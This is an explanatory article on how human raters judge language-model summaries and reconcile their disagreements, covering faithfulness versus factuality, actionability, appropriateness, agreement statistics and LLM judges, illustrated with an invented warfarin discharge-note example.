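# How human evaluators disagree about language-model summaries, and how their ratings are reconciled

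## How people rate generated summaries

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write summaries of news stories, meetings, scientific papers and hospital records. In a human evaluation, people called evaluators or raters read a summary, usually alongside the original document, and rate it on a stated criterion, such as whether it is accurate or whether its reader could act on it. Raters often disagree about the same summary, and someone must then combine their ratings into one result or decide to keep them separate. The result may be published as a score, help a hospital decide to buy a system, or serve as the answer key for later tests. How far it can be trusted depends on how people arrived at it.

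In an invented example, a doctor writes in a patient's hospital discharge note that the team stopped warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, because of bleeding. The clinic will decide on 14 March whether to restart it, and the patient must repeat a creatinine test, a blood test of kidney function, in one week. A language model summarizes the note, writing that warfarin "will be restarted" on 14 March and that kidney function "should be monitored". Careful people can disagree about how good this summary is.

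### The parts of a rating task

A rating task starts with the source document, the generated summary and a choice of item. An item is the unit that receives one rating, and it may be a whole summary, a sentence or a single claim. The warfarin summary gets one verdict if evaluators rate it as a whole, but if they rate each sentence, they may fail its first half and find the second only vague. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, had evaluators label 2,044 sentences one at a time. Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, broke 226 summaries of cancer research into 19,646 separate facts.

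Evaluators then need a rubric, the written instructions that define the criterion and each point of its scale. Without a rule for doubtful cases, two evaluators with the same doubt could give opposite ratings. *Averaging Bias* (2026) contains a strict rubric for an automated judge, a language model that rates text in place of a person. A sentence passes only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it, and a judge in doubt must fail the sentence. Under that rule, an evaluator unsure about "will be restarted" would have to fail the sentence containing it.

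*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Summarization Tasks in the Medical Domain* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found that evaluators rate summaries in several ways. Some answer yes or no, some use a Likert scale (ordered points, often from 1 for poor to 5 for excellent), and others count errors or measure how much editing a text needs before it is acceptable. A yes/no scale penalizes small errors heavily because it has no rating between acceptable and unacceptable. Scales with more points allow finer distinctions but lead to more disagreement.

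*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five recent models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Its 1,820 samples ranged from Chinese web novels to European Union law, and each source had six summaries, one by a person and one by each model. Three evaluators rated every sample independently, without knowing who or what had written each summary, and each saw the six in a different random order. They scored the summaries from 1 to 5 for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked all six. The researchers reconciled the evaluators' ratings into one result by averaging them, whereas other teams hold discussions or ask another person to adjudicate. The human summary's win rate, the share of comparisons in which evaluators placed it above a given model's, was between 66% and 90%, depending on the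 model and the collection, although evaluators found the text of GPT-5.4 and Claude more coherent.

The good agreement that Liu and colleagues report is among evaluators chosen partly for agreeing. Candidates first rated 20 trial samples, and the team admitted only those whose scores correlated at 0.65 or more with an expert's on every criterion, using one expert per field. Of 787 candidates, 167 passed. The team later excluded anyone whose ratings drifted too far from the other evaluators'. In the Dutch hospital evaluation *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (2026), two clinicians from a pool of eight rated each of 292 cases using written definitions. They had no calibration session to align their interpretations of those definitions, so any differences remained in the data.

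### Faithful, true, or both

A summary is faithful if the source document supports everything in it, and factual if everything in it is true. People mix the two up because they usually occur together, but a summary can be either one without the other.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes whether a summary is faithful to its article from whether it is true. For example, one model's summary of a BBC article about the race for mayor of London mentioned the "2016" election, which was the correct year but did not appear in the article. Evaluators first marked every span of text that the article did not support. They then judged whether each of the 1,869 summaries with at least one such span was true, with access to Wikipedia and Google. For the best system of 2020, 26.9% of summaries were faithful and another 7.8% were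 unfaithful but true. Most of what those early systems added was wrong. The journalists' own summaries were no more faithful, as 76.9% contained something the evaluators could not find in the article, presumably because the journalists knew things they had left out of it.

Statements that are true but absent from the source have become a larger part of the problem with newer models. Ding and colleagues report that even with leading models such as GPT-5, about 6% of summary sentences are hallucinated, meaning the source contradicts or doesn't support them. On average, about another 9% can be confirmed only with outside knowledge. In one example, the source says the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket, and the summary says he has won the Masters Tournament six times. Whether a rater sees this as a paraphrase or an unsupported claim depends on whether they know that Masters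 winners receive a green jacket.

The definition of faithfulness can even reverse a comparison between human and model summaries. Stenzl and colleagues found that 88.9% of the facts in model-written scientific summaries passed a faithfulness check, against 61.6% in plain-language summaries written by people. They suspect that the human writers had added context for lay readers. The check also used only the title and abstract, so correct details from the body of the paper would have failed. Similarly, in Liu and colleagues' science-news collection, human summaries scored below the model average when only the source counted as evidence, but recovered when outside evidence counted too.

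Readers can't tell from a rating's label alone which quality a team measured. For example, *Exploring the Role of AI in Enhancing Nuclear Medicine Report Impressions* (2026) uses "correctness" to mean faithfulness, that is, factual accuracy relative to the findings section of the same report.

The warfarin summary shows how faithfulness differs from truth. The clinic may well restart the drug on 14 March, which would make the sentence true, but it would still be unfaithful because the doctor had recorded the decision as open. And if the doctor had mistyped the date of the visit, a summary that copied the date would be faithful but false.

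### Actionability and appropriateness

A summary is actionable if its intended reader can tell from it what to do, and when. The best-known instrument for measuring this is the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT), from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). AHRQ's *What Is the PEMAT?* defines materials as actionable when people of diverse backgrounds and levels of health literacy "can identify what they can do based on the information presented".

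Shoemaker, Wolf and Brach's *An Instrument To Assess the Understandability and Actionability* lists seven actionability items for printed text. An evaluator checks whether the material clearly identifies at least one action, addresses the user directly, and breaks any action into manageable, explicit steps. The other four items cover tangible tools (such as checklists), instructions for calculations, explanations of charts, and visual aids. The score is the percentage of applicable items that the material satisfies. Much of this suits a leaflet better than a two-sentence summary. No item covers timing, so "Have your kidneys tested" could satisfy several of them even if the summary omitted the deadline.

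Evaluators nonetheless use the tool on model-written text. In *Large language models versus expert clinicians in optimizing Chinese patient education materials* (2026), leaflets on jaw-joint disorders originally averaged 16.7% for actionability, compared with 46.7% after clinicians revised them and between 80.0% and 97.8% after language models did. These scores don't measure accuracy. AHRQ warns that a material can be very understandable and still contain inaccurate information, and the same is true of actionability. For example, "will be restarted on 14 March" gives a clear plan with a date, but the plan is wrong. In *Evaluating large language models for lay summaries of radiology reports* (2026), evaluators accordingly rated inaccurate information and actionable information as separate criteria.

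Appropriateness measures whether the content, tone and level of detail suit the reader and the setting. It has no measurement tool as well established as PEMAT, and it depends more than the other two criteria on which reader the evaluator has in mind. For example, a sentence that suits a cardiologist may confuse or frighten a patient.

Suppose three people rate the warfarin summary from 1 to 5. Their rubric defines factuality as being supported by the source, and it mentions "the intended reader" without specifying who that is.

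| Criterion | Evaluator A, pharmacist | Evaluator B, hospital physician | Evaluator C, nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality (as faithfulness) | 1: restarting is undecided in the note and settled in the summary | 4: right drug, right date, wording a little too firm | 3: one sentence wrong, one acceptable |
| Actionability | 2: no named test and no one-week deadline | 4: any doctor would know to order a creatinine | 3: a date for the warfarin, none for the blood test |
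| Appropriateness | 2: far too certain about a drug stopped for bleeding | 5: brief, in the tone colleagues expect | 3: a patient at home would need plainer words |

The three raters disagree because of differences in interpretation, not carelessness. A and B noticed the same discrepancy over warfarin but weighed it differently. B pictured a doctor as the reader, while C pictured a patient. The average factuality rating, 2.7, matches none of their opinions.

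### QUEST, a framework for health care

Hospitals that want to run such evaluations have had little standard procedure to follow. In *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024) reviewed 142 studies. Only 41 reported that evaluators were blind to where a text came from, and 80 gave no information about blinding. The team used the review to build QUEST, which groups 17 dimensions of quality under the five principles its name stands for: quality of information, understanding, expression, safety and trust. In QUEST, actionability falls under usefulness, and appropriateness falls under relevance. An invented statement could lower both the accuracy score and the fabrication score, which falls under safety.

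In the first of the procedure's three phases, a team decides what the model is for, who will use it and what would count as success, and chooses dimensions, evaluators and sample size to match. Tam and colleagues give the example of an imaginary hospital that wants summaries of emergency-department notes. It samples 130 notes and recruits four physicians, two nurses and a pharmacist. After two hours of training, the seven evaluators rate ten summaries, discuss their differences and revise the guidelines, then spend two weeks rating the full set. The sample size of 130 comes from the upper range of earlier studies, so it reflects custom more than a calculation of how many notes are needed.

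In the second phase, the team measures how much the evaluators agree. If agreement is too low, the team retrains them and has them repeat the ratings until they reach consensus, for instance a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.7. In the third phase, the team takes the mean or median rating as the final score. Retraining should make ratings more consistent, but it makes them more accurate only if the evaluators converge on the right reading of the rubric.

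### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far a repeated measurement, by the same evaluators or others, would give the same result. Validity is how far a rating measures what it is supposed to measure. A simple model shows how they come apart. Write evaluator *j*'s rating of item *i* as

x<sub>ij</sub> = q<sub>i</sub> + b<sub>i</sub> + e<sub>ij</sub>

where q is the quality in question, b is an error that all evaluators share on that item, and e is an error peculiar to one of them. Comparing evaluators with each other can reveal only e. Had A, B and C all spotted "14 March" in both texts, skipped the verb and given factuality a 5, their agreement would have been perfect and b would have been large. Recruiting thirty more people with the same habit would not have helped.

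In the reverse case, where b is zero but e is large, individual ratings scatter so widely that a single one is nearly useless, but the average of many can still be close to q. Low reliability also limits validity, although high reliability does not guarantee it. With random errors, a score's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability, so a reliability of 0.49 caps that correlation at 0.7.

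In *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* (2026), nine physicians rated discharge notes with a standardized tool, and their agreement was only 0.326 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Expert-rated accuracy and safety of patient-facing dental radiology responses* (2026), three radiologists agreed far more closely on chatbot answers about dental X-rays, but the researchers caution that their agreement coefficients do not establish validity. Part of that agreement came from score differences between the chatbot set-ups, and raters can agree on which set-up is weaker without being able to tell its better answers from its worse ones.

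Testing validity requires evidence from outside the panel. PEMAT's developers gathered it from consumers, and AHRQ still advises trying materials with some patients. Clinical rubrics often lack such evidence. Croxford and colleagues found that many include too little detail about how they were created for anyone to assess their validity.

### Why human ratings still matter

Language models now do much of the rating. Stenzl and colleagues had 19,646 facts to check, too many for a panel of oncologists, so they used five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and had human experts review a few hundred of the facts for comparison. Agreement between the model panel and the human panel was highest when at least four of the five models had to accept a fact. Under that rule kappa was 0.67, compared with about 0.43 among the experts themselves.

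Model judges have done worse in other comparisons. In the pilot study *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* (2025), they caught significant shortcomings but often confused one criterion with another, and their scores correlated poorly with the experts'. In the discharge-note evaluation, pairs of physicians preferred the same model's note in 62% to 74% of direct comparisons. The judge, the older open model Qwen 2.5 72B, agreed with individual physicians in 46% to 58%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Newer judges look better on at least one broad question. The five models that Liu and colleagues tested ranked human summaries above model-written ones, as the human evaluators had, and did so somewhat more decisively.

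All of these comparisons use human ratings as the standard. If everyone who rated the warfarin summary had accepted the erroneous "will be restarted", a judge would have looked more accurate for accepting it too than for catching the error.

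## Why evaluators disagree about factuality

An evaluator who marks a sentence "supported" or "unsupported" first makes several decisions. They find the relevant evidence in the source, then decide which inferences from it to accept, whether outside knowledge counts, and how far the sentence may stray from the source before they mark it unsupported. If a summary makes several claims, they also combine the verdicts into one. Two careful evaluators can disagree at any of these steps. Most of the studies below measure faithfulness, even if they call it something else.

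### Finding the evidence

An evaluator can accept a claim after finding one supporting passage, but has to search the whole source to reject it as unsupported. Suppose the appointment list in the warfarin note reads "14 March: warfarin clinic", and the doctor's remark that the decision about restarting is still open comes two pages later. An evaluator who stops at the list may accept "will be restarted on 14 March", while one who reads on will reject it.

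*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) tested whether highlighting the relevant source passages helps evaluators check summaries. The team took 100 statements from summaries of science-fiction stories about 5,000 words long and planted errors, such as a changed name or an added negation, in 50 of them. Evaluators judged 93% of the statements correctly without highlights and 92% with them, and the highlights saved time only on the first few statements of a summary. Nearly all the evaluators the team questioned said they had to read the entire story anyway. Errors of this kind are clear-cut once someone finds the right passage, so the result is only weak evidence about cases where people read the same passage differently.

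Agreement also varies with the kind of source. *UniSumEval* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2024) measured it for nine kinds of text with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. Alpha was 0.78 for how-to articles and everyday conversations, but 0.42 for medical papers and 0.43 for interviews. For meetings it was 0.65, higher than for most long texts, whereas professional linguists rating an earlier set of meeting summaries had reached only 0.40. Lee and colleagues showed their evaluators an automated judge's verdict with its reason, and highlighted the source sentences most similar to the one being checked. Some of the higher agreement may therefore come from evaluators making the same mistake after reading the same verdict. The team inserted attention checks to catch anyone who just accepted the machine's answer.

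### Deciding which inferences to accept

Under the definition Krishna and colleagues used, a statement passes if the source doesn't contradict it and it is "directly stated, heavily implied, or logically entailed". Evaluators can disagree about how heavy an implication has to be. In an example from *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a source announces a street festival on 2 and 3 February, and the summary says that some streets will be closed on those days. One evaluator accepts this as obvious, while another fails the sentence because the source doesn't mention closures. In a harder case, the source expects 50,000 visitors to a downtown festival, and the summary says that it "will significantly boost local business". An evaluator may infer "boost" from common sense, but perhaps not "significantly".

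Ding and colleagues distinguish sentences that paraphrase the source from those that require an inference from it. They call a sentence explicitly supported if it follows from the source and every event, relation and state in it has an equivalent there. If it follows but some part has no equivalent, they call it implicitly supported. In their data, 61% of sentences were explicitly supported and 13% implicitly, so more than one in six supported sentences required an inference.

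Researchers have studied this kind of disagreement most closely in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one short text follows from another. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) draws on an earlier experiment with 50 annotators, whose disagreements proved reproducible. When disagreement on an item is reproducible, adding raters gives a better estimate of how people split but doesn't remove the split. Agreement can mislead as well, since *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) found that people who chose the same label sometimes had different reasons. Only explanations from the raters themselves can show where their reasoning diverged, but *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) notes that some older datasets asked one group for labels and another group to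 explain them afterwards.

### Deciding whether outside knowledge counts

Ding and colleagues give summary sentences that depend on outside knowledge a separate category. The source supports a sentence if it entails it, meaning that the sentence must be true if the source is. If the source entails the sentence only when combined with knowledge of the world, the sentence is "out-dependent". Evaluators who choose that label must cite a reliable web page, so the verdict doesn't depend on what they happen to know.

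Evaluators must still judge where knowledge of language ends and knowledge of the world begins. Ding and colleagues treat the first as part of the source and put only the second into E, but the two overlap, as with Nicklaus's green jackets. In an example from Koupaee and colleagues, a source reports more dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, and the summary refers to "feel-good neurotransmitters in the brain's reward center". A neurologist will recognize this as a paraphrase, but a layperson would have to look up two facts.

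Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) found in a pilot for *FaithBench* that many passages required knowledge of European sports terms that their evaluators lacked. They removed those passages, which probably helps agreement on the rest but doesn't settle how to rate a summary that only some evaluators can check.

### Deciding how much a deviation matters

*Averaging Bias* lists summary sentences that human evaluators accepted but a later reviewer found unsupported. One summary cites Resolution 20-0386 where the source has 21-0386. Another reports unanimous support for a resolution, although the source records only that "the ayes have it". A third says the city "will provide" a 10.4-acre parcel for housing, although the council had only heard a recommendation to approve a term sheet at the meeting being summarized.

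The original evaluators may have overlooked these differences or judged them too small to matter, and the label would be the same in either case. A strict rubric removes that judgment by failing every unsupported detail, but then a wrong digit in a resolution number counts as much as a wrong drug. Without such a rubric, evaluators set their own thresholds, and a sensible threshold depends on the reader. A wrong resolution number is tolerable for a resident who wants to know what the council did, but not for a clerk who has to look the resolution up.

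### How large a unit to judge

All of these decisions get harder when a single rating covers more text. Yet Krishna and colleagues surveyed research on long summaries in 2023 and found that 37 of the 44 papers with human evaluation of such summaries had asked evaluators to rate the whole summary at once.

They compared that practice with ratings of small units, using 120 summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical papers. In one condition three evaluators gave each whole summary a score. In the other, three evaluators marked every clause or similar short unit as faithful (1) or not (0), and the summary's score was the average over its n units:

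F = (F<sub>1</sub> + F<sub>2</sub> + … + F<sub>n</sub>) / n

On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between evaluators fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for the stories. For the biomedical papers, it fell from 11.8 to 7.3, and from 11.7 to 9.3 for summaries in which the team had blocked the copying of long phrases. Both methods ranked the summarization systems in the same order.

Part of this improvement comes from how the scores are calculated. If two evaluators each reject a different clause out of ten, both give the summary 90, so their scores have no spread even though they disagree about two clauses. The comparison for the stories also involved different groups of people, because the whole-summary scores came from an earlier project. Lee and colleagues report a kappa of 0.64 for agreement on the individual units, which is respectable but not exceptional.

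The formula also gives every unit the same weight. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that some units matter more, such as those in a medical summary that state the treatment and the outcome. They add that importance is hard to define consistently across fields and depends on the reader, so a weighted score would bring back some of the disagreement that small units remove.

Later researchers have used a unit smaller than the clause, the atomic claim, which is small enough to be true or false as a whole. Splitting a text into such claims also takes judgement. In *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025) had two people independently split three German administrative documents, and agreement still varied widely after several revisions of the guidelines. They ask how many facts there are in "The dog was brown and very tall". Annotators also treat conditions differently, with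 one repeating the "if" in every claim that depends on it and another leaving it out. Claims that can stand alone tend to be long, because shorter ones often leave out context they depend on.

Evaluators who agree about what a note says can still score its summary differently, because they divide the summary into claims differently. Suppose a summary says "warfarin will be restarted on 14 March" and "kidney function should be monitored", and the note supports only the statement about kidney function. An evaluator who treats each statement as one claim finds support for one of two, or 50%. An evaluator who separates the restart from its date finds support for one of three, or 33%.

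The usual remedy for lost context, described in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025), is to rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone. Whoever rewrites the claim must decide what "it" or "her" refers to, and a wrong guess introduces an error that was not in the summary. Some claims cannot be checked at all. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that treating examples and hypotheticals as checkable can penalize a text unfairly, and the instructions in *TriQua* (2026) limit extraction to claims that an outside fact-checker could in theory verify. Even when a model had drafted the claims, the two annotators for *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) took an average of 35.7 seconds per sentence to correct them and another 48.2 seconds to reach consensus.

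Evaluators agree much more when they are given a fixed list of claims. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume*, Sood, Gardiner and Condell (2026) asked two annotators to check 741 decisions by a model that had already split meeting summaries into claims. The annotators' kappa was between 0.79 and 0.84, depending on the criterion. These values measure agreement on the verdicts but not on how to split a summary into claims, where Schmidt and colleagues found much of the disagreement.

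### Turning sentence verdicts into one label

Under the usual strict definition, a summary is faithful only if every sentence in it is. If faithful sentences are labeled 1 and unfaithful ones 0, the summary's label is the minimum of its sentence labels. *Averaging Bias* (August 2026) examines whether people who give one label to a whole summary follow this rule. Its example is a three-sentence summary with one error. The minimum of 1, 1 and 0 is 0, so the summary should fail, but the mean is 0.67, and someone who judges by overall impression may well pass it.

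The four benchmarks they examined have a label for each summary but none for its sentences, so five open models judged the sentences instead. For each judge, the researchers correlated the benchmark's labels with the minimum of the sentence verdicts and with their mean. If people follow the strict rule and the judge makes no mistakes, the correlation with the minimum is exactly 1. The correlation with the mean, ρ, is lower. For summaries of M sentences, each faithful with probability p independently of the others,

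ρ² = M p<sup>M−1</sup> / (1 + p + … + p<sup>M−1</sup>)

With three sentences and p = 0.9, ρ is about 0.95. If the mean still does as well as the minimum, people probably aren't following the strict rule.

Real judges make mistakes, and these distort the minimum more than the mean. If a judge wrongly flags one sentence in a ten-sentence summary with no errors, the minimum falls from 1 to 0, but the mean falls only to 0.9. The researchers calculated how high a judge's error rate could be before the test stopped working, and estimated the actual rates by labeling the 492 sentences of 100 summaries themselves. The limit was 17.5% on AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% on AggreFact-Other, and on the other two benchmarks any rate below 50% was low enough. All five judges stayed within these limits.

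| Benchmark | Summaries | Judges for which the mean tracked the labels better | Share of passed summaries in which all five judges flagged a sentence | Flagged sentences that a reviewer confirmed as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

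The mean and the minimum often had similar correlations with the labels. On HaluEval, the largest judge's mean correlated at 0.47 and its minimum at 0.39, while on AggreFact-CNN the two correlations were almost equal. But a small gap doesn't show that people were strict, because in a simulation of AggreFact-CNN with a perfect judge, the mean's correlation was only 0.03 higher than the minimum's even when 60% of the labels came from averaging.

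The manual review is more direct evidence. For each benchmark, the researchers themselves reviewed up to 25 summaries that had a passing label even though all five judges had flagged a sentence. They confirmed 61 of the 78 flagged sentences. The samples are small, and because the review covered only sentences that all five judges had flagged, the confirmation rate can't be extended to other sentences.

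The two benchmarks with unanimous results also provide the weakest evidence. On AggreFact-Other, 54% of the sentences in the hand-labeled sample were fragments or otherwise unclear. Only 4% of the sampled summaries mixed faithful and unfaithful sentences, and only mixed summaries can show a difference between the minimum and the mean. *Averaging Bias* treats HaluEval's labels as human, but Ding and colleagues list its annotator as ChatGPT. If they are right, the clearest of the four results does not measure human judgment.

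The same pattern held within single sentences. On two further datasets with human labels for each sentence, the mean score of a sentence's atomic claims predicted its label better than the minimum did in all ten comparisons. But the reviewer confirmed only 9 of 20 flagged cases there, so the judges' own mistakes may explain part of the pattern. The study gives good evidence that summaries with passing labels can contain real errors. It gives weaker evidence that people literally average, since an evaluator who never noticed a bad sentence would give the same label as one who noticed and forgave it. A team that wants one bad sentence to fail a summary can collect a label for each sentence and take the minimum.

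### Adding a category for doubtful cases

Some teams no longer make evaluators label every case "faithful" or "unfaithful". For *FaithBench*, Bao and colleagues collected 660 summaries by ten models from 2024, choosing passages on which automatic detectors disagreed. Evaluators could mark a span of text as "unwanted", "benign" or "questionable". Benign spans lack support in the source, but a reader would accept them as true or reasonable. Questionable spans are ones that people might classify differently. Each summary received the worst label given to any of its spans.

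The extra labels let evaluators record doubt, but they disagreed about which summaries were questionable. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.748 for the clear categories alone and 0.58 when "questionable" was a separate category and benign summaries were counted as consistent. Both figures were measured after the evaluators had discussed their differences. Before that, agreement was sometimes no better than chance.

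How a team counts doubtful cases can change which model looks best. GPT-4o had unwanted content in 39% of these deliberately difficult summaries and GPT-3.5 Turbo in 44%. When questionable and benign content was also counted, GPT-4o did worse, at 66% compared with 62%. The same issue affects newer models. Ding and colleagues found 6% of GPT-5's sentences unfaithful and put 16% in their "not sure" categories, nearly all as out-dependent.

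They also criticize the *FaithBench* labels as too vague to apply consistently. They use their own "ambiguous" label only for sentences with two plausible readings that lead to different verdicts. For example, one summary says that a factory was "relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source supports this if 2007 is the year of the protests, but not if it is the year of the move. Fewer than 1% of their sentences were ambiguous in this sense.

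Koupaee and colleagues found far more ambiguous sentences, 131 of 770 (17%) from meeting summaries, but they used different texts and a different definition of ambiguity. About 29% of their ambiguous sentences involve an unstated inference, like the street closures, which Ding and colleagues might count as implicitly supported. Another 29% contain wording with more than one possible meaning, as when restaurants must "post" calorie counts, which could be on the menu or online. The largest group, 34%, involves context, such as when a summary merges separate topics or drops a qualification. Even professional linguists often disagreed about which sentences were ambiguous, with a kappa of about 0.40 before two experts reviewed their answers.

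Ambiguous sentences seem to cause much of the apparent error in automated judging. When Koupaee and colleagues removed them, agreement between a Llama 3 judge and the human labels rose from an alpha of 0.52 to 0.67. But a broad category of ambiguity can also include plain mistakes. In one of their examples of ambiguity, a council increases library funding and postpones a decision on longer park hours, and the summary says that it approved longer library hours. Most readers would call that false. "Warfarin will be restarted" could also be labeled ambiguous because it has lost an important qualification.

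Teams need a way to tell ambiguous items from mislabeled ones. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) used four models to find suspect items in fact-checking benchmarks, then had two people examine the models' reasoning. If both found the reasoning wrong and saw nothing debatable, they attributed the problem to model error and kept the original label. Ding and colleagues adapted the method for their dataset but left the final decision to human annotators, because disagreement among models alone doesn't show whether a sentence is ambiguous or mislabeled.

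## Why evaluators disagree about actionability and appropriateness

Evaluators can check a summary's faithfulness against the source, but ratings of actionability and appropriateness also depend on who will read the summary, what that reader is able to do, what harm a misunderstanding could cause, and how much caution the setting calls for. If the rubric doesn't specify these things, evaluators make different assumptions about them.

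### The intended reader

One evaluator can give the warfarin summary three different ratings, depending on which reader they imagine. In this invented example, the general practitioner has to arrange the blood test, the hospital specialist runs the warfarin clinic and has the full note, and the patient is at home with some tablets left.

| Intended reader | Faithfulness | Actionability | Appropriateness |
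|---|---|---|---|
| General practitioner | 1 | 2: neither the test nor its one-week deadline | 3: right length, too certain about the restart |
| Hospital specialist | 1 | 4: the date is enough to prepare for the visit | 4: brief, in familiar terms |
| Patient | 1 | 1: nothing to do about the kidneys, and a wrong plan for the warfarin | 1: no explanation, and a risk of restarting too early |

Actionability and appropriateness depend on who reads the summary, but faithfulness doesn't, because the note leaves the restart undecided for every reader. The wrong verb does little damage if the reader is the specialist, who will make the decision on 14 March, but the patient might take a tablet that morning without waiting for the clinic. It would be hard to write one version that earned top marks for all three readers, because naming the blood test and explaining why it matters would help the patient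 but tell the specialist nothing new.

The assumed audience affects real ratings too. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), annotators scored AI-generated images, not text, separately for harm to themselves and harm to other people. They agreed more about harm to others (0.66) than about harm to themselves (0.57), and the gap between the two scores differed between men and women. A question about "harm" that doesn't specify who might be harmed would mix the two.

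### The evaluator's job

The people who write a medical summary and those who act on it often have different jobs. Phadke, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions*, asked both groups about the same texts. An impression is the short conclusion of a radiology report, which other doctors use to plan treatment. They used 200 CT scan reports from an American cancer center, 50 by each of four radiologists. Each report had three impressions: the radiologist's own, one by GPT-4.1, and one by a commercial system that the company Rad AI had trained on two to five years of the same radiologists' reports.

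The four radiologists rated the impressions for their own cases, while three other radiologists and three oncologists rated 80 cases each. None of them knew who or what had written an impression. The radiologists scored completeness, correctness and conciseness from 1 to 3. The oncologists scored clarity and clinical utility, which is the closest the study comes to measuring actionability. Everyone also rated possible harm to the patient and picked a favorite impression. The team did not train or calibrate the raters because it wanted clinicians' everyday views.

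Both groups of radiologists preferred the human and Rad AI impressions to GPT-4.1's, the independent radiologists by about 30 percentage points and the original authors by 40 to 49. The oncologists had no significant preference. GPT-4.1's impressions averaged 75 words, compared with 41 for the radiologists' and 34 for Rad AI's, and the radiologists rated GPT-4.1's very low for conciseness. The oncologists found GPT-4.1's impressions slightly clearer than the shorter ones, but no more useful.

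Having written the text also seems to affect ratings a little. Radiologists rated their own impressions as slightly more complete than Rad AI's (2.87 against 2.74), while independent radiologists saw no significant difference (2.73 against 2.66). Radiologists who wrote an impression had already decided which findings to mention, and may have judged completeness by that decision. Some may also have recognized their own phrasing. In the 2023 study *Evaluation of GPT-4’s Chest X-Ray Impression Generation*, impressions that a radiologist believed were written by a human averaged 18.11 points, compared with 13.41 for those the radiologist believed were written by AI. The belief may have changed the scores, or the radiologist may have attributed impressions to AI because they were weaker.

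Rad AI funded the 2026 study and employs or has employed several of its authors, including the first author, who drafted the paper and helped analyze the data. Phadke and colleagues nonetheless declare that the funder had no role in interpreting the data or preparing the manuscript. The company benefits from the finding that its system nearly matched radiologists, and from the conclusion that quality is subjective, since that favors a product that adapts to each user. The low agreement among evaluators supports this conclusion but also weakens the study's comparison of the systems.

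### Agreement when nearly every rating is high

Among the independent radiologists and the oncologists, two raters scored 40 of the cases, which allowed the team to measure agreement with alpha.

| Criterion | Raters | Mean for radiologists' own impressions | Mean for Rad AI | Mean for GPT-4.1 | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | Independent radiologists | 2.72 | 2.80 | 1.36 | 0.67 |
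| Completeness | Independent radiologists | 2.73 | 2.66 | 2.91 | 0.30 |
| Correctness | Independent radiologists | 2.80 | 2.85 | 2.88 | 0.03 |
| Clarity | Oncologists | 2.79 | 2.76 | 2.92 | 0.05 |
| Clinical utility | Oncologists | 2.68 | 2.68 | 2.69 | −0.09 |

The alphas for correctness and clinical utility are about what random marking would produce. But most ratings were at the top of the scale, and alpha can then be low even if raters usually give the same score. Suppose two radiologists each give a 3 to a random 85% of impressions and a 2 to the rest. They will match about 75% of the time, but alpha will be about zero. So the radiologists may have agreed on the correctness of most impressions. The low alpha does mean that when one marked an impression down, the other was hardly more likely than usual to mark down the same one. The few low marks may have been slips, or the raters may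 have objected to different things.

Near-uniform ratings can't be the whole explanation. The clinical utility scores varied at least as much as the completeness scores but had a lower alpha, though different people gave the two sets of scores. The choice of a favorite is stronger evidence, because the independent radiologists as a group split almost evenly between the human and Rad AI impressions and sometimes chose GPT-4.1's. Their alpha for this choice was still only 0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.23). The good agreement on conciseness may come mostly from an obvious difference in the length of GPT-4.1's impressions.

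The clinicians in the Dutch hospital evaluation, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, had no calibration either, and their ratings were also bunched at the top. Median correctness was 5 out of 5 for both the physicians' summaries and GPT-4o's. Yet the agreement figures look excellent:

| Criterion | Agreement on model-written summaries | Agreement on physician-written summaries |
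|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Correctness | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Conciseness | 0.88 | 0.86 |

The 0.88 for completeness lies outside its printed confidence interval, so one of the two is probably a misprint. The team used Gwet's AC2, a chance-corrected coefficient that, unlike alpha, tends to stay high when most ratings are identical. So the correctness figures of 0.93 here and 0.03 in the radiology study don't show that the Dutch clinicians agreed more. They also worked without the full patient records, so both could have given a 5 despite a plausible error.

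When rating the model's summaries, the clinicians agreed least on completeness, which depends on what the next doctor needs to know. Nine of the 20 summaries that scored 2 or less for completeness lacked the management plan, which the next doctor needs in order to act.

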